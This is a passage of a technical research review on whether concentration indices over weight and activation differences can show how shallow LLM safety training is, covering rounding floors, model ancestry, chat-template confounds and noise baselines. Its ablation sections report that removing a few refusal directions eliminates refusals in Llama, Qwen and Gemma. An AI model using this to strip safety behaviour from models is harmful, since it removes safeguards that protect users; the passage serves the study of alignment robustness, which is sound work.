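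The second check is the share of entries in each matrix's ΔW that are exactly zero. In Altaf's first round of runs with bf16 weights, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. With fp32 weights, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. Among released models, the share was 14% for one Qwen2.5 update, and 39% and 52% for the preference training and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2 1B. If one file is in fp32 and the other in bf16, one should round the fp32 file to bf16 before counting, or almost no entries will match exactly.

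Zeros in the weight difference can also mean that the developer froze part of the model. Freezing usually makes the difference zero across whole matrices, while rounding scatters zeros through a matrix. Rounding also leaves more zeros among the large weights, where the gaps between bf16 values are wider. Sorting the zeros by matrix and by weight size helps distinguish freezing from rounding.

The third check, which Altaf calls the rounding floor, is for indices over directions.

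1. For every weight in both models, draw a random error of up to half the local bf16 gap.
2. Subtract one matrix of errors from the other and find the largest singular value of the result. This is the floor.
3. Count the directions of the real update that are stronger than the floor. Rounding errors of that size could not have produced them alone.

In most of the released updates that Altaf checked this way, at least 91% of the directions were above the floor. For the two later OLMo stages, only 13% and 3% were. Those two updates amount to a few real directions on top of rounding, so Altaf does not treat their very low stable ranks as evidence that preference training is shallow. The ranks were about 0.012 of the maximum, against 0.080 for the supervised stage. The floor is a cautious test because the simulation treats the rounding errors in the two files as independent. When a weight barely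 moves, its errors are nearly the same in both files and mostly cancel.

### Checking that the models belong together

The fourth check is whether the aligned model descends from the base model. Altaf found that the released supervised version of OLMo 2 1B apparently does not descend from the main released base model. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00 over all 112 matrices. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated, so the two models did not seem to share even their random starting weights. The model's documentation does not explain why.

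A concentration index would not have revealed the mistake. The stable rank of the difference between these unrelated models was 0.077 of the maximum, close to the 0.080 for the real supervised update and far below the 0.336 for random noise. Altaf found a suitable base model, with a cosine of 0.995, among the checkpoints from a later phase of pretraining.

Labels on a download page are not enough to prevent this. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has an optional field for naming a model's base, but the site doesn't verify what is entered. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parentage.

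Related models can have a low cosine. Altaf measured cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 between models and their bases after long further training on code or mathematics. Rotating the axes or reordering the hidden units can also bring the cosine close to zero. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test of ancestry that these rewrites do not affect. On GPT-2 and a simpler kind of network, the test perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independent models, including models trained to imitate the original's outputs. But even if the test links a rewritten model to the base, one still has to restore the original axes before subtracting the weights.

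A high cosine can also mislead if the two models are siblings that developers trained separately from the same parent. Their difference then combines two fine-tunings, and the index describes neither. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses other models from the same family to tell parent and child from siblings. A high cosine also does not show which model came first, but this hardly matters for a concentration index, since swapping the two models only reverses the sign of the update.

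Even a checkpoint the model was trained from may be the wrong one to subtract. In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while preference training and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a percent. The update from the base model to the final model had almost exactly the same size and stable rank as the supervised update alone. If the developer had taught refusal in the preference stage, an index computed on the whole difference would have reflected almost none of that change.

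## Measure activation changes under matched prompts

A weight difference includes everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes that don't affect how the model processes harmful requests. To see what differs on harmful requests, a developer can run only those requests through the original and fine-tuned models and subtract one set of activations from the other. But the result also depends on which requests the developer picked and how the software formatted them.

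Each column of the activation shift matrix holds the difference between the two models' activations on one prompt, taken at the prompt's last token in a chosen layer. Nakamura counts the directions needed to capture 95% of the matrix's energy. Dividing that count by the model's width (the number of entries in each column) gives an effective-rank ratio.

### What the chat template adds

Aligned models are usually chat models. Before a chat model reads a request, software wraps it in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Base models come without a template, so researchers usually give them the bare request. The usual comparison therefore changes the model and the text at the same time. A little algebra separates the two changes:

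h_aligned(chat) − h_base(raw) = [h_aligned(chat) − h_base(chat)] + [h_base(chat) − h_base(raw)].

The first bracket compares the two models on identical text. The second involves only the base model, so none of it can come from alignment.

The template also changes which token is measured. The last token of a bare request varies from prompt to prompt, while a templated request always ends in the same token, typically a marker. Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves the variation in final words in the matrix, which probably explains some of the extra directions that the usual comparison finds.

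### Four matrices for three model families

Nakamura measured how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each paired with its instruction-tuned version. The prompts were 200 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and fraud, and 200 benign factual questions as controls. Both models in each pair read the prompts with and without the aligned model's template, which allowed four comparisons:

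- Naive: the aligned model with the template, minus the base model without it.
- Template-matched: the aligned model minus the base model, both with the template.
- Within-aligned: the aligned model with the template, minus the same model without it.
- Difference-in-differences: the template-matched shift on each harmful request, minus the average template-matched shift on the control questions.

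The table gives the approximate number of directions that hold 95% of the energy on harmful requests, averaged over layers.

| Matrix | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-matched | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within-aligned | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | 41 | 43 | 59 |

Matching the template lowered the effective-rank ratio by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. A higher rank means a less concentrated shift, so the naive comparison, without matched templates, *understates* concentration. Nakamura reverses this in the first recommendation, warning that the naive difference "over-states concentration", but correctly says elsewhere in the paper that it overstates the number of dimensions.

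Ranks other than the template-matched one can also be defended. On Gemma and Qwen, the difference-in-differences matrix has an even higher rank than the naive matrix. Nakamura uses the template-matched matrix to count directions and the difference-in-differences matrix to find the direction specific to safety.

### Finding the refusal direction

The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is the aligned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Nakamura compared it with the strongest direction of each matrix. The absolute cosine similarity was 0.18 to 0.37 for the naive matrices and 0.18 to 0.39 after template matching. It was 0.77 on Llama, 0.86 on Gemma and 0.50 on Qwen for the difference-in-differences matrices.

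A hypothetical example shows why matching the template was not enough. Suppose alignment shifts every activation by 10 along one direction, whatever the prompt, and shifts activations on harmful requests by a further 2 along the refusal direction. The strongest direction of change on harmful requests is then mostly the shared shift, and its cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.20. Subtracting the average shift on the control prompts removes the shared shift and leaves only the shift along the refusal direction, so the cosine becomes 1.

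The recovery is less independent than it looks, though. Let r_aligned be the aligned model's harmful-minus-harmless average and r_base the same quantity for the base model. The average column of the difference-in-differences matrix is r_aligned − r_base, and the refusal direction is r_aligned. Because the two share a term, we should expect some similarity whatever the training did. A high cosine is still informative, because it would be lower if the base model already separated harmful from harmless requests strongly along some other direction. That could explain Qwen's lower cosine, though Nakamura takes it as a sign of a more distributed safety mechanism.

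### Matching the template is not neutral

If both models get the template, the base model may never have learned what the markers mean. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base writes gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Part of a template-matched shift may therefore come from learning the chat format during fine-tuning, which has little to do with safety. Subtracting the control shift removes the part that is the same for harmful and benign prompts.

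Another option is to leave the template off both models. *LLM DNA* (2025), which infers from models' answers whether they are related, found that this improved its accuracy by 1–3% and describes it as the fairer comparison. It is riskier for studying safety training, because Zhang and colleagues found that aligned models carry strong signals of harmfulness at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the measurement could miss much of what safety training added.

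Some researchers match the wording of prompts but not the template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, giving both models the same phrasing but using the template only for the tuned model. Nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models, and this similarity is more convincing because the formats differed. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had effects more than twice as large as those of the same heads in the base model. That difference is harder to interpret because either the training or the template could have caused it. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, switches the template on and off to separate its effect from that of training.

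The problem mostly disappears if both models are already chat models. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it further to refuse jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. Both models had already been trained on the chat template, and the fine-tuning between them targeted little except refusal. A developer who still has the checkpoint from just before safety training should compare it with the safety-trained model.

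Pan and colleagues fitted the linear map, plus a constant, that best turned the old activations into the new ones, rather than taking the singular values of the shifts directly. They then analysed how this map differed from one that leaves activations unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough to describe the difference in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. The two methods also used different training data, so the contrast may not come from DPO itself.

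Their counts aren't comparable with Nakamura's because the constant absorbs any shift shared by all prompts, and the map's singular values weight common and rare input directions equally. We also can't tell from a count of one in the early layers whether those layers changed a lot or barely at all.

### Subtracting the mean, and where to stop counting

Nakamura counted 12 to 17 directions without removing a large shift that all the harmful requests share. Centring removes this shift by subtracting the average column from every column before the singular values are computed. It raised the counts to 78 for Llama, 76 for Gemma and 80 for Qwen, four to seven times as many.

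Subtracting the mean shift can make a highly concentrated change look evenly spread. For example, four prompts might produce shifts of (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The energy is 400 along the first direction and 2 along each of the others, so the first direction holds 99% of it. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0, 0), removes all the energy along the first direction and leaves the rest split equally between the other two.

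The uncentred count is the right one for estimating how much of the shift would disappear if someone removed a few directions, while the centred count describes how much the shift varies across harmful requests. A paper that reports "effective rank" should say which count it used, because the two counts here are 12 and 78.

It is unclear what the shared shift represents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in the activation difference. But the same analysis of three base models and their chat versions produced no result clearly beyond its baseline.

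The number of directions also depends on the 95% threshold. In the middle layers of Llama, it takes about 15 directions to capture 95% of the template-matched energy, about four to capture 90%, and only one to capture 80%. For Gemma, the corresponding numbers are 20, six and one.

### Two hundred prompts allow at most 200 directions

A matrix with 200 columns has at most 200 independent directions, however wide the model is. If the energy were equal in all 200, 190 of them would hold 95% of it, so Llama's effective-rank ratio cannot exceed 190/4,096, or 0.046. That maximum, rather than 1, is the right comparison for the measured ratio of 0.0029. Llama's 12 directions are about 6% of the possible 190, and its 78 directions after centring are about 41%.

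Nakamura checked whether the number of prompts was limiting the uncentred count. At one middle layer of Llama, the count was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. At a middle layer of Gemma, it was 12, 22 and 24. Both had nearly levelled off, so 200 prompts seem to be enough there. It is less clear that 200 are enough at less concentrated layers. Qwen's count rises from 5 at layer 13 to 49 at layer 24, and when Nakamura resampled the prompts at layer 24, leaving about 126 different ones in each sample, the count averaged 36. The centred counts are higher still, so they may also depend on the number of prompts.

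The participation ratio has the same weakness, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive how large it is. Under some simplifying assumptions,

1/measured ≈ 1/prompts + 1/units + 1/true.

The "units" are recorded neurons. We can record all of them in a language model, so that term hardly matters. The prompts term comes from pairing each prompt with itself. When all the shifts have the same length, the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared cosine between shifts over all pairs of prompts, including these self-pairs. The cosine for a self-pair is always 1, so with 200 prompts the self-pairs add 1/200, or 0.005, to the average. If the shifts actually spread over 1,000 directions, pairs of different prompts add only about 0.001, so the measured participation ratio is about 1/0.006, or 167.

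A shift with a true value of 100 would measure about 67, and one with a true value of 12 would measure about 11. Measured values are therefore nearly right for concentrated shifts, but they make diffuse shifts look far more concentrated than they are. Two models with true values of 100 and 1,000 would seem to differ by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10.

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over combinations of different prompts. They tested the correction on a Llama 3 base model with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The ordinary estimate was much too low when they used few sentences, while the corrected one stayed steady. The correction applies to the participation ratio but not to the 95% count, which is a good reason to report the participation ratio for activations.

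### Ordinary concepts are concentrated too

A count of 12 directions out of 4,096 is weak evidence that safety training is shallow, because Nakamura found similarly low counts for concepts unrelated to safety. Matrices for the difference between English and French, or between questions and statements, needed about 32 to 35 directions in Llama and 31 to 37 in Gemma, compared with 12 and 17 for safety. The effective-rank ratios for these ordinary concepts were only 1.9 to 2.7 times as high as for safety, and all were at or below about 1% of the model's width. Nakamura concludes that low rank is a general property of concepts that models represent as directions.

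The control questions offer a closer comparison because they went through the same template-matched procedure. Their shifts were spread over about 24 directions in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. The shift on harmful requests was therefore about twice as concentrated as the control shift in Llama and Gemma, and about equally concentrated in Qwen. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because requests for help with a crime could resemble one another more than factual questions do.

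### Removing the directions

A low count does not show that refusal depends on the directions counted. To test whether it does, Nakamura removed the strongest template-matched directions from the aligned models' middle-layer activations and measured refusal on 100 new harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage refused. The random column gives the percentage after removing the same number of randomly chosen directions.

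| Directions removed | Llama | Llama, random | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | – | 96 |
| 1 | 85 | 97 | 92 |
| 3 | 80 | 94 | 54 |
| 5 | 92 | 93 | 24 |
| 10 | 66 | 96 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 87 | 1 |
| 50 | 3 | 95 | 1 |

Removing a single direction cut Gemma's refusals from 99% to zero, while removing a random direction left them at 99%. So in all three families, refusal depends on something in these directions. Removing refusal took one direction in Gemma, about ten in Qwen, and 20 or more in Llama.

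The index would have ranked the three models in reverse order. Gemma's shift was the least concentrated, at 17 directions, and Llama's was the most concentrated, at 12, yet refusals were easiest to remove from Gemma and hardest to remove from Llama. Three models with counts this close can't establish that the relationship is reversed, but they don't support trusting the model whose change is more spread out. The index also had its best chance with this kind of disturbance, because Nakamura's argument links concentration to the removal of directions and doesn't cover further fine-tuning.

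In Llama, the stronger directions were also not always the more important ones. Removing the strongest direction alone lowered refusal to 84%, removing the second strongest alone left it at 99%, and removing the third, fourth or fifth alone gave 94%. Refusal also rose from 80% to 92% when the number of directions removed increased from three to five. Nakamura therefore recommends measuring refusal after removing several different numbers of directions, with a random comparison each time, and not assuming that directions with larger singular values are more important.

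Finding a direction closer to the refusal direction didn't help much either. On Llama, removing the strongest difference-in-differences direction left refusal at 87%, about the same as removing the strongest template-matched direction, even though the former's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was more than twice as high. When Nakamura removed three to ten directions, the difference-in-differences ones did more damage than the template-matched ones, but at twenty they did less.

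The refusal rates may be inaccurate. Nakamura counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 15 phrases, and reports that this method agreed completely with a stricter model-based judge on 150 Llama answers. But the paper also describes seven answers that contain a refusal phrase and then comply, on which the two methods should disagree. Phrase matching also counts nonsense as compliance, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the model still writes sensibly after twenty directions are removed.

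### One ratio, two outcomes

Nakamura also ran a controlled test on a small network with 20 inputs and 128 hidden units. The network learned an ordinary yes-or-no task together with a "safety" rule to answer 0 whenever the first three inputs were all above 1. One version learned the rule through a change along a single direction, another through ordinary fine-tuning, and several more with an added penalty that encouraged the change to spread out. The effective-rank ratio was 0.008 for the single-direction version, 0.17 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.33 to 0.40 for the versions with the penalty, which is the order we would hope for if the ratio measures how spread out a change is.

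Two of the spread-out versions had the same ratio of 0.40 but behaved very differently. With a moderate penalty, the network followed the rule 86% of the time with all 128 directions intact and 100% after losing 80 of them. With a penalty ten times as strong, it followed the rule 71% of the time with all directions intact and only 10% after losing 40. Nakamura takes this as a warning against training a model to raise the ratio, because the penalty can spread the change out without spreading the part that safety depends on.

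The brittle version is convincing, but the robust one is less so, because it is strange for a network to follow a rule better after losing most of its directions. The safe answer was always 0, so a network that had lost its information and answered 0 to everything would also score 100%. Its accuracy on the ordinary task after the removal would show whether that happened.

### Small shifts can change many sparse features

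The choice of units matters for activations, as it does for weights. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B IT, separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after each run, first directly and then through a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable subjects. The dictionary of 262,144 features came from the model before fine-tuning and stayed fixed throughout.

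The cosines in the table compare activations at layer 22 of 26 before and after training. The last two columns give the strongest direction's share of the centred shift.

| Task | Cosine, raw activations | Cosine, sparse features | Top direction, layer 7 | Top direction, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 | 89% | 20% |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 | 68% | 17% |
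| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 | 79% | 33% |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 | 75% | 18% |

The raw activations hardly changed direction, but the sparse features changed a lot. Both results can hold because a few large components can dominate the cosine similarity. For example, if an activation goes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98, but a feature that responds only to positive values of the second number would switch off.

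Concentration depended more on the layer than on the task. The safety run looked extremely concentrated at layer 7, but at layer 22 its strongest direction held only a fifth of the energy. Concentration fell in the same way in the mathematics run, so a developer who measured only one layer could call either kind of training narrow or diffuse, depending on the layer.

In the direct comparison, safety training changed the sparse features more at layer 22, where the cosine was 0.707, than at layer 7, where it was 0.898. Chopra singles out safety as the only task that disrupted more features at layer 7 than at layer 22, 30 against 10. But Chopra listed the ten most disrupted features for each direction that passed a statistical threshold, so the counts show only that three directions passed at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

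The sparse features may also exaggerate the change. Each feature is off below a threshold, so a tiny shift can turn off one that was barely on. A random shift of the same size would also switch some features, but Chopra does not measure how many. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 0.980 to 0.707 comes from what the model learned.

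## Compare with noise and with training that has no safety content

Like Chopra's results, an index over weights needs baselines. To judge whether a stable rank at 10% of the maximum is concentrated, we need to know the index's value for an update with no structure and its value after equally long training on something unrelated to safety.

### What the indices give on pure noise

Suppose every entry of an update is an independent draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. Some entries are larger than others by chance, so an index over single weights will still show concentration. For a long list of amounts, the Gini index equals

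G = E[max(X, Y)] / E[X] − 1,

where X and Y are two amounts picked at random and E is the average over many picks. If the amounts are the absolute sizes of normal draws with variance 1, the average is 0.80 and the average of the larger of two is 1.13, so the Gini index is 0.41 (exactly √2 − 1). If the amounts are energies, the averages are 1 and 1.64, and the Gini index is 0.64 (exactly 2/π). The effective number from the Herfindahl index is a third of the weights. A paper could report a Gini index of 0.64 and an effective third of the weights, and be describing random numbers.

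Larger units average out these chance differences. Across matrices of 896 by 896 entries, noise gives a Gini index of about 0.001, so nearly any real update will look concentrated by comparison. A control fine-tune is therefore a more useful baseline than noise for layers and matrices.

For directions, an m×n matrix of draws with variance 1 has a total energy of about mn, and its largest singular value is about √m + √n. The stable rank is therefore about

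mn / (√m + √n)²,

which is n/4 for a square matrix. The participation ratio is about mn/(m + n), or n/2 for a square matrix. Shape matters as well. Altaf measured the stable rank of noise in a small Qwen2.5 model, as a fraction of the maximum, and got 0.25 for the square query matrices and 0.54 for the narrower key matrices. Someone who compared the raw values would conclude that the query matrices were twice as concentrated.

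A LoRA update needs its own baseline because its rank is capped. A rank-8 update can have at most eight directions, and a random one for a large matrix has a stable rank between 7 and 8. Any such update would look extremely concentrated next to an ordinary random matrix with thousands of directions, whatever the training data.

### What the optimizer does to the index

Training that taught the model nothing would still differ from noise, because the optimizer leaves its own pattern in the weight changes. Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount, so the Gini index over weights is near 0 after that step, whether the training example was a refusal, a soup recipe or nonsense. The resulting updates differ almost entirely in the signs of the weight changes, which don't affect an index over shares.

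An index over directions can show maximum concentration after the same step, even though the step is spread as evenly as possible over the weights. If a matrix receives its gradient from a single token, the gradient's entries have the form uᵢvⱼ, where u and v are two lists of numbers. Their signs are sign(uᵢ) · sign(vⱼ), so Adam's step, like the gradient, has only one direction.

Longer training changes both values. If each weight moved up or down by the same amount at random on every step, its total change would approach a normal distribution, and the Gini index would settle near 0.41. Real gradients aren't random, but the example shows why a control fine-tune should match the length of training as well as the model and optimizer.

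### One update under five measures

Altaf fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, keeping the weights in fp32 so that rounding could not erase the update. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table compares the Qwen model's instruction update with that baseline. Each value is a fraction of the largest possible rank, averaged over matrices.

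| Measure | Instruction update | Noise | Gap below noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the threshold count but 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by the stable rank. Both results are right because the threshold count includes the long tail of weak directions, which hold most of the energy, while the stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share of the energy. That share averages 4.2% for the update and 0.6% for noise. The made-up update A had ten directions by one measure and 2.2 by the other for the same reason.

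The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. When Altaf raised it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value, the gap between the instruction update and noise grew from 2% to 18%. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted directions and found that reinforcement learning updates averaged more than 99% of the highest possible rank, which is about what a random matrix would score.

A stable rank far below that of noise does not by itself indicate a superficial change either. The Qwen model's pretrained weights, which are not a superficial adjustment, have a stable rank of 0.178 on the same scale. The instruction update is more concentrated than that, but we still need to know whether the instructions contributed to the concentration.

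### Training on Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Altaf repeated the training on other data, with the same model, optimizer and number of training tokens. One control used Wikipedia articles, another used Python code, and a third used those Wikipedia articles with the words in each one shuffled. The preference runs started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The table gives stable rank as a fraction of the maximum.

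| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code, same number of tokens | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Python code, same number of steps | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Preference pairs | 0.053 | – |
| Preference pairs, half of them reversed | 0.055 | – |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

Training Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave nearly the same stable rank when the number of tokens was equal. On SmolLM2, the stable rank differed between datasets. Repeating a run with a new seed and a new sample of data changed it by at most 0.0003, far less than the gaps between datasets. But the stable rank for instructions fell between those for Wikipedia and code, so even on SmolLM2 it can't be used to identify the instruction run as alignment training.

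There are two rows for code because Python files are long. With the same number of tokens, the code runs took only about 700 optimizer steps, against about 1,850 for instructions. Matching the steps instead required more than twice as many tokens and made the code update less concentrated in both models. No single control can match both tokens and steps, so it is worth running one for each.

Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update on both models, with 9% of the energy in the strongest direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. This result could support concentration indices, because a model can learn little from scrambled text beyond how common each word is, and learning only that is about as superficial as training can be. Altaf tested a related explanation, that the update mainly pushes the model towards common words. In the last third of the Qwen model, the update's strongest directions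 did line up with word frequency, but so did those of the instruction and code updates. The cause remains unknown. Even if the high concentration for scrambled text does reflect superficial learning, the index did not separate instructions from an encyclopedia, where the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts a difference.

The preference runs are the stricter test because both used the same prompts and answers. The model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer in 65% of about 190 new pairs, while the one trained with half the pairs reversed was at chance, with 51%. Their updates had the same size and nearly the same value on all five measures. Almost all of the concentration therefore came from something other than the preferences. But the preference learning was fairly weak, and the comparison covers one small model.

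These runs used general-purpose instructions and preference pairs, so they test instruction training and preference training in general, not refusal training. Training on refusals alone might change a model in ways that these runs did not, so a developer who wants to interpret an index for such a run needs controls matched to it.

Results from released models don't support the index either. In all 13 pairs Altaf measured, the update's stable rank was between 1.6 and 27 times lower than that of noise. Whether instruct updates are more concentrated than specialist ones depends on model size. In Qwen2.5 models with half a billion weights, the official instruct update (0.280) was less concentrated than the coding update (0.194). At 1.5 billion weights, the instruct update (0.051) was far more concentrated than the coding and mathematics updates (0.191 and 0.200). The specialists also had much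 more training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of content. Even with the same half-billion-weight base and the same broad kind of training, the official instruct update had almost three times the stable rank of Altaf's own instruction run.

### Case study: an unchanged effective rank

The best-known argument that infers superficial training from an index uses the full weight matrices. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy effective rank of W in seven base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and in their instruct versions. The values were almost identical before and after post-training. For example, the key matrix in layer 4 of Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. Across all the models, the average effective rank was about 85% of the maximum.

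Wu and colleagues treat effective rank as a measure of how many dimensions a matrix really uses. They argue that if post-training doesn't change this number, it probably keeps the directions established in pretraining and only recombines them, so the knowledge from pretraining survives. They present this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, along with other evidence such as the finding in their group's earlier paper, *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version differ by less than 2% on average.

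An unchanged effective rank does not imply unchanged directions, because effective rank depends only on the singular values. Multiplying W by a rotation matrix can change all its output directions without changing any singular value.

There is also an ordinary reason for the rank to stay put. A standard result, Weyl's inequality, limits how far an update can move each singular value:

|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(ΔW).

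A small update can't move the large singular values much, whatever it contains. The small ones could still change a lot relative to their size, so Altaf tested the effect by adding random updates of the same size as the real ones. Across seven pairs of base and instruct models, both the real and random updates changed the effective rank of W by at most 0.5%. The real updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, so post-training does differ from random change, but we can see this only by comparing the two.

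The random updates were not harmless. The table shows what happened to Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model plus a random update, first draw | 4.1% |
| Base model plus a random update, second draw | 4.8% |
| Base model plus an update with the real singular values but random directions | 5.8% |
| Instruct model | 64.5% |
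| Instruct model plus a random update | 11.9% |

The update with random directions is the strongest evidence against concentration indices in general. It has the same singular values as the real update, and therefore the same Gini index over directions, participation ratio and stable rank. No index computed from those singular values could distinguish the real update, which produced a working assistant, from the one with random directions, which ruined the model.

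The base and instruct models received the problems in different formats, which complicates the comparison. When Altaf added the real update to the base model's attention and MLP weights and kept the base model's format, the model scored only 19.9%, but many answers ran past the length limit. Of the answers that finished, 42% were correct, compared with 7–8% after a random update. Random updates therefore do damage the model, although this result comes from one small model and one kind of task.

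The test also shows that size alone can't measure depth, since the random updates matched the real ones in size. Size may still indicate how much ordinary post-training a model has had. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared eight model families and found that those with larger updates gained more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.82. With only eight families, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.97.

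### An edit based on the effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, finds the singular directions of ΔW, uses the effective rank of ΔW to decide how many of the strongest to keep, and weakens the rest. Average scores over five benchmarks rose for all seven models, by 0.38 to 1.71 points. If the weak directions were harmful leftovers of post-training, these gains would be a practical reason to care about effective rank.

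The noise baseline makes that unlikely. ΔW has a high effective rank because noise does too. In Qwen3-0.6B, the cutoff keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy. The Timber result for this model came from multiplying the weak directions by 0.8. That removes a fifth of each, so the edit has only 0.2² × 1.1%, or about 0.04%, of the update's energy. Yet the reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose from 23.7% to 28.8%, or about ten questions.

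Altaf tried the same edit and measured a gain of 0.9 points on those questions, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to +3.9. With only 198 questions, a gain of one to three points remains possible, and Altaf's prompt, answer format and length limit differed from the original ones. On GSM8K, stronger versions of the edit had no detectable effect. Shrinking the whole update to about three quarters of its size, without choosing any directions, raised the GSM8K score by 3.4 points but seemed to lower accuracy on the science questions.

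### A fixed spectrum and large changes in behaviour

A later paper, *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026), confirms the measurement on many more models. It covers 29 training stages, such as supervised training of a base model or reinforcement learning on a supervised model, in open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. For each matrix, it compares the list of singular values before training with the list after, using cosine similarity. The average similarity exceeded 0.9999 at every stage, including one where the update was 29% as large as the weights. The stable rank of W never changed by more than about 3%.

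Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base version of MiMo-7B raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 9.6% to 49.7%, but changed the stable rank of its weights by only 0.02%. If we took an unchanged spectrum as a sign of superficial training, we would have to call this improvement superficial too.

Qi, Tang and Zhu explain how this can happen by writing each update in terms of the base model's singular directions. The diagonal part of the update changes the strength of existing connections between input and output directions. The off-diagonal part connects input directions to different output directions. A third part, present only when the matrix isn't square, lies outside the base model's directions. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has singular values 10 and 8, an update of energy 2 with entries 1 and 1 on the diagonal changes them to 11 and 9. An update of the same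 energy with entries 1 and −1 off the diagonal changes them only to 10.06 and 8.06, although the model now connects inputs and outputs differently.

This also explains why random updates hardly change the spectrum. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, only one entry in 4,096 is on the diagonal, so a random update has about 0.02% of its energy there. Most of the real updates in *GRRR* had no more than about 1% there.

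The researchers then removed the diagonal part and retested the models. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had raised the mathematics score by at least a point, the score without the diagonal part stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. They conclude that the useful part of post-training is usually in the other components. This is weak evidence for most of the models, because the diagonal part was so small that removing a random part of the same size also made little difference.

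Only two updates had much energy on the diagonal, and they gave opposite results. For a Qwen3-8B model, removing the diagonal part lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2. For a 1.5-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, removing the diagonal part lowered performance by 20.3 points, and the model often kept reconsidering its answer without finishing. The case for the off-diagonal part is therefore plausible, but fewer models support it than the count of 24 suggests. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* also reports that the part of reinforcement learning updates that helps reasoning lies largely within the base model's spectral space, whereas *GRRR* found that the part outside it could often recover most of the gain on its own.

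Nobody disputes that the spectrum stays nearly fixed. Wu and colleagues call the change superficial, while Qi, Tang and Zhu call it a reorganisation of how the model uses its weights. The spectrum can't show which description is right because it doesn't include which inputs connect to which outputs.

### Comparing updates with their signs

One way to recover the content is to compare two updates entry by entry and keep the signs. The cosine similarity between updates A and B is

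cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖),

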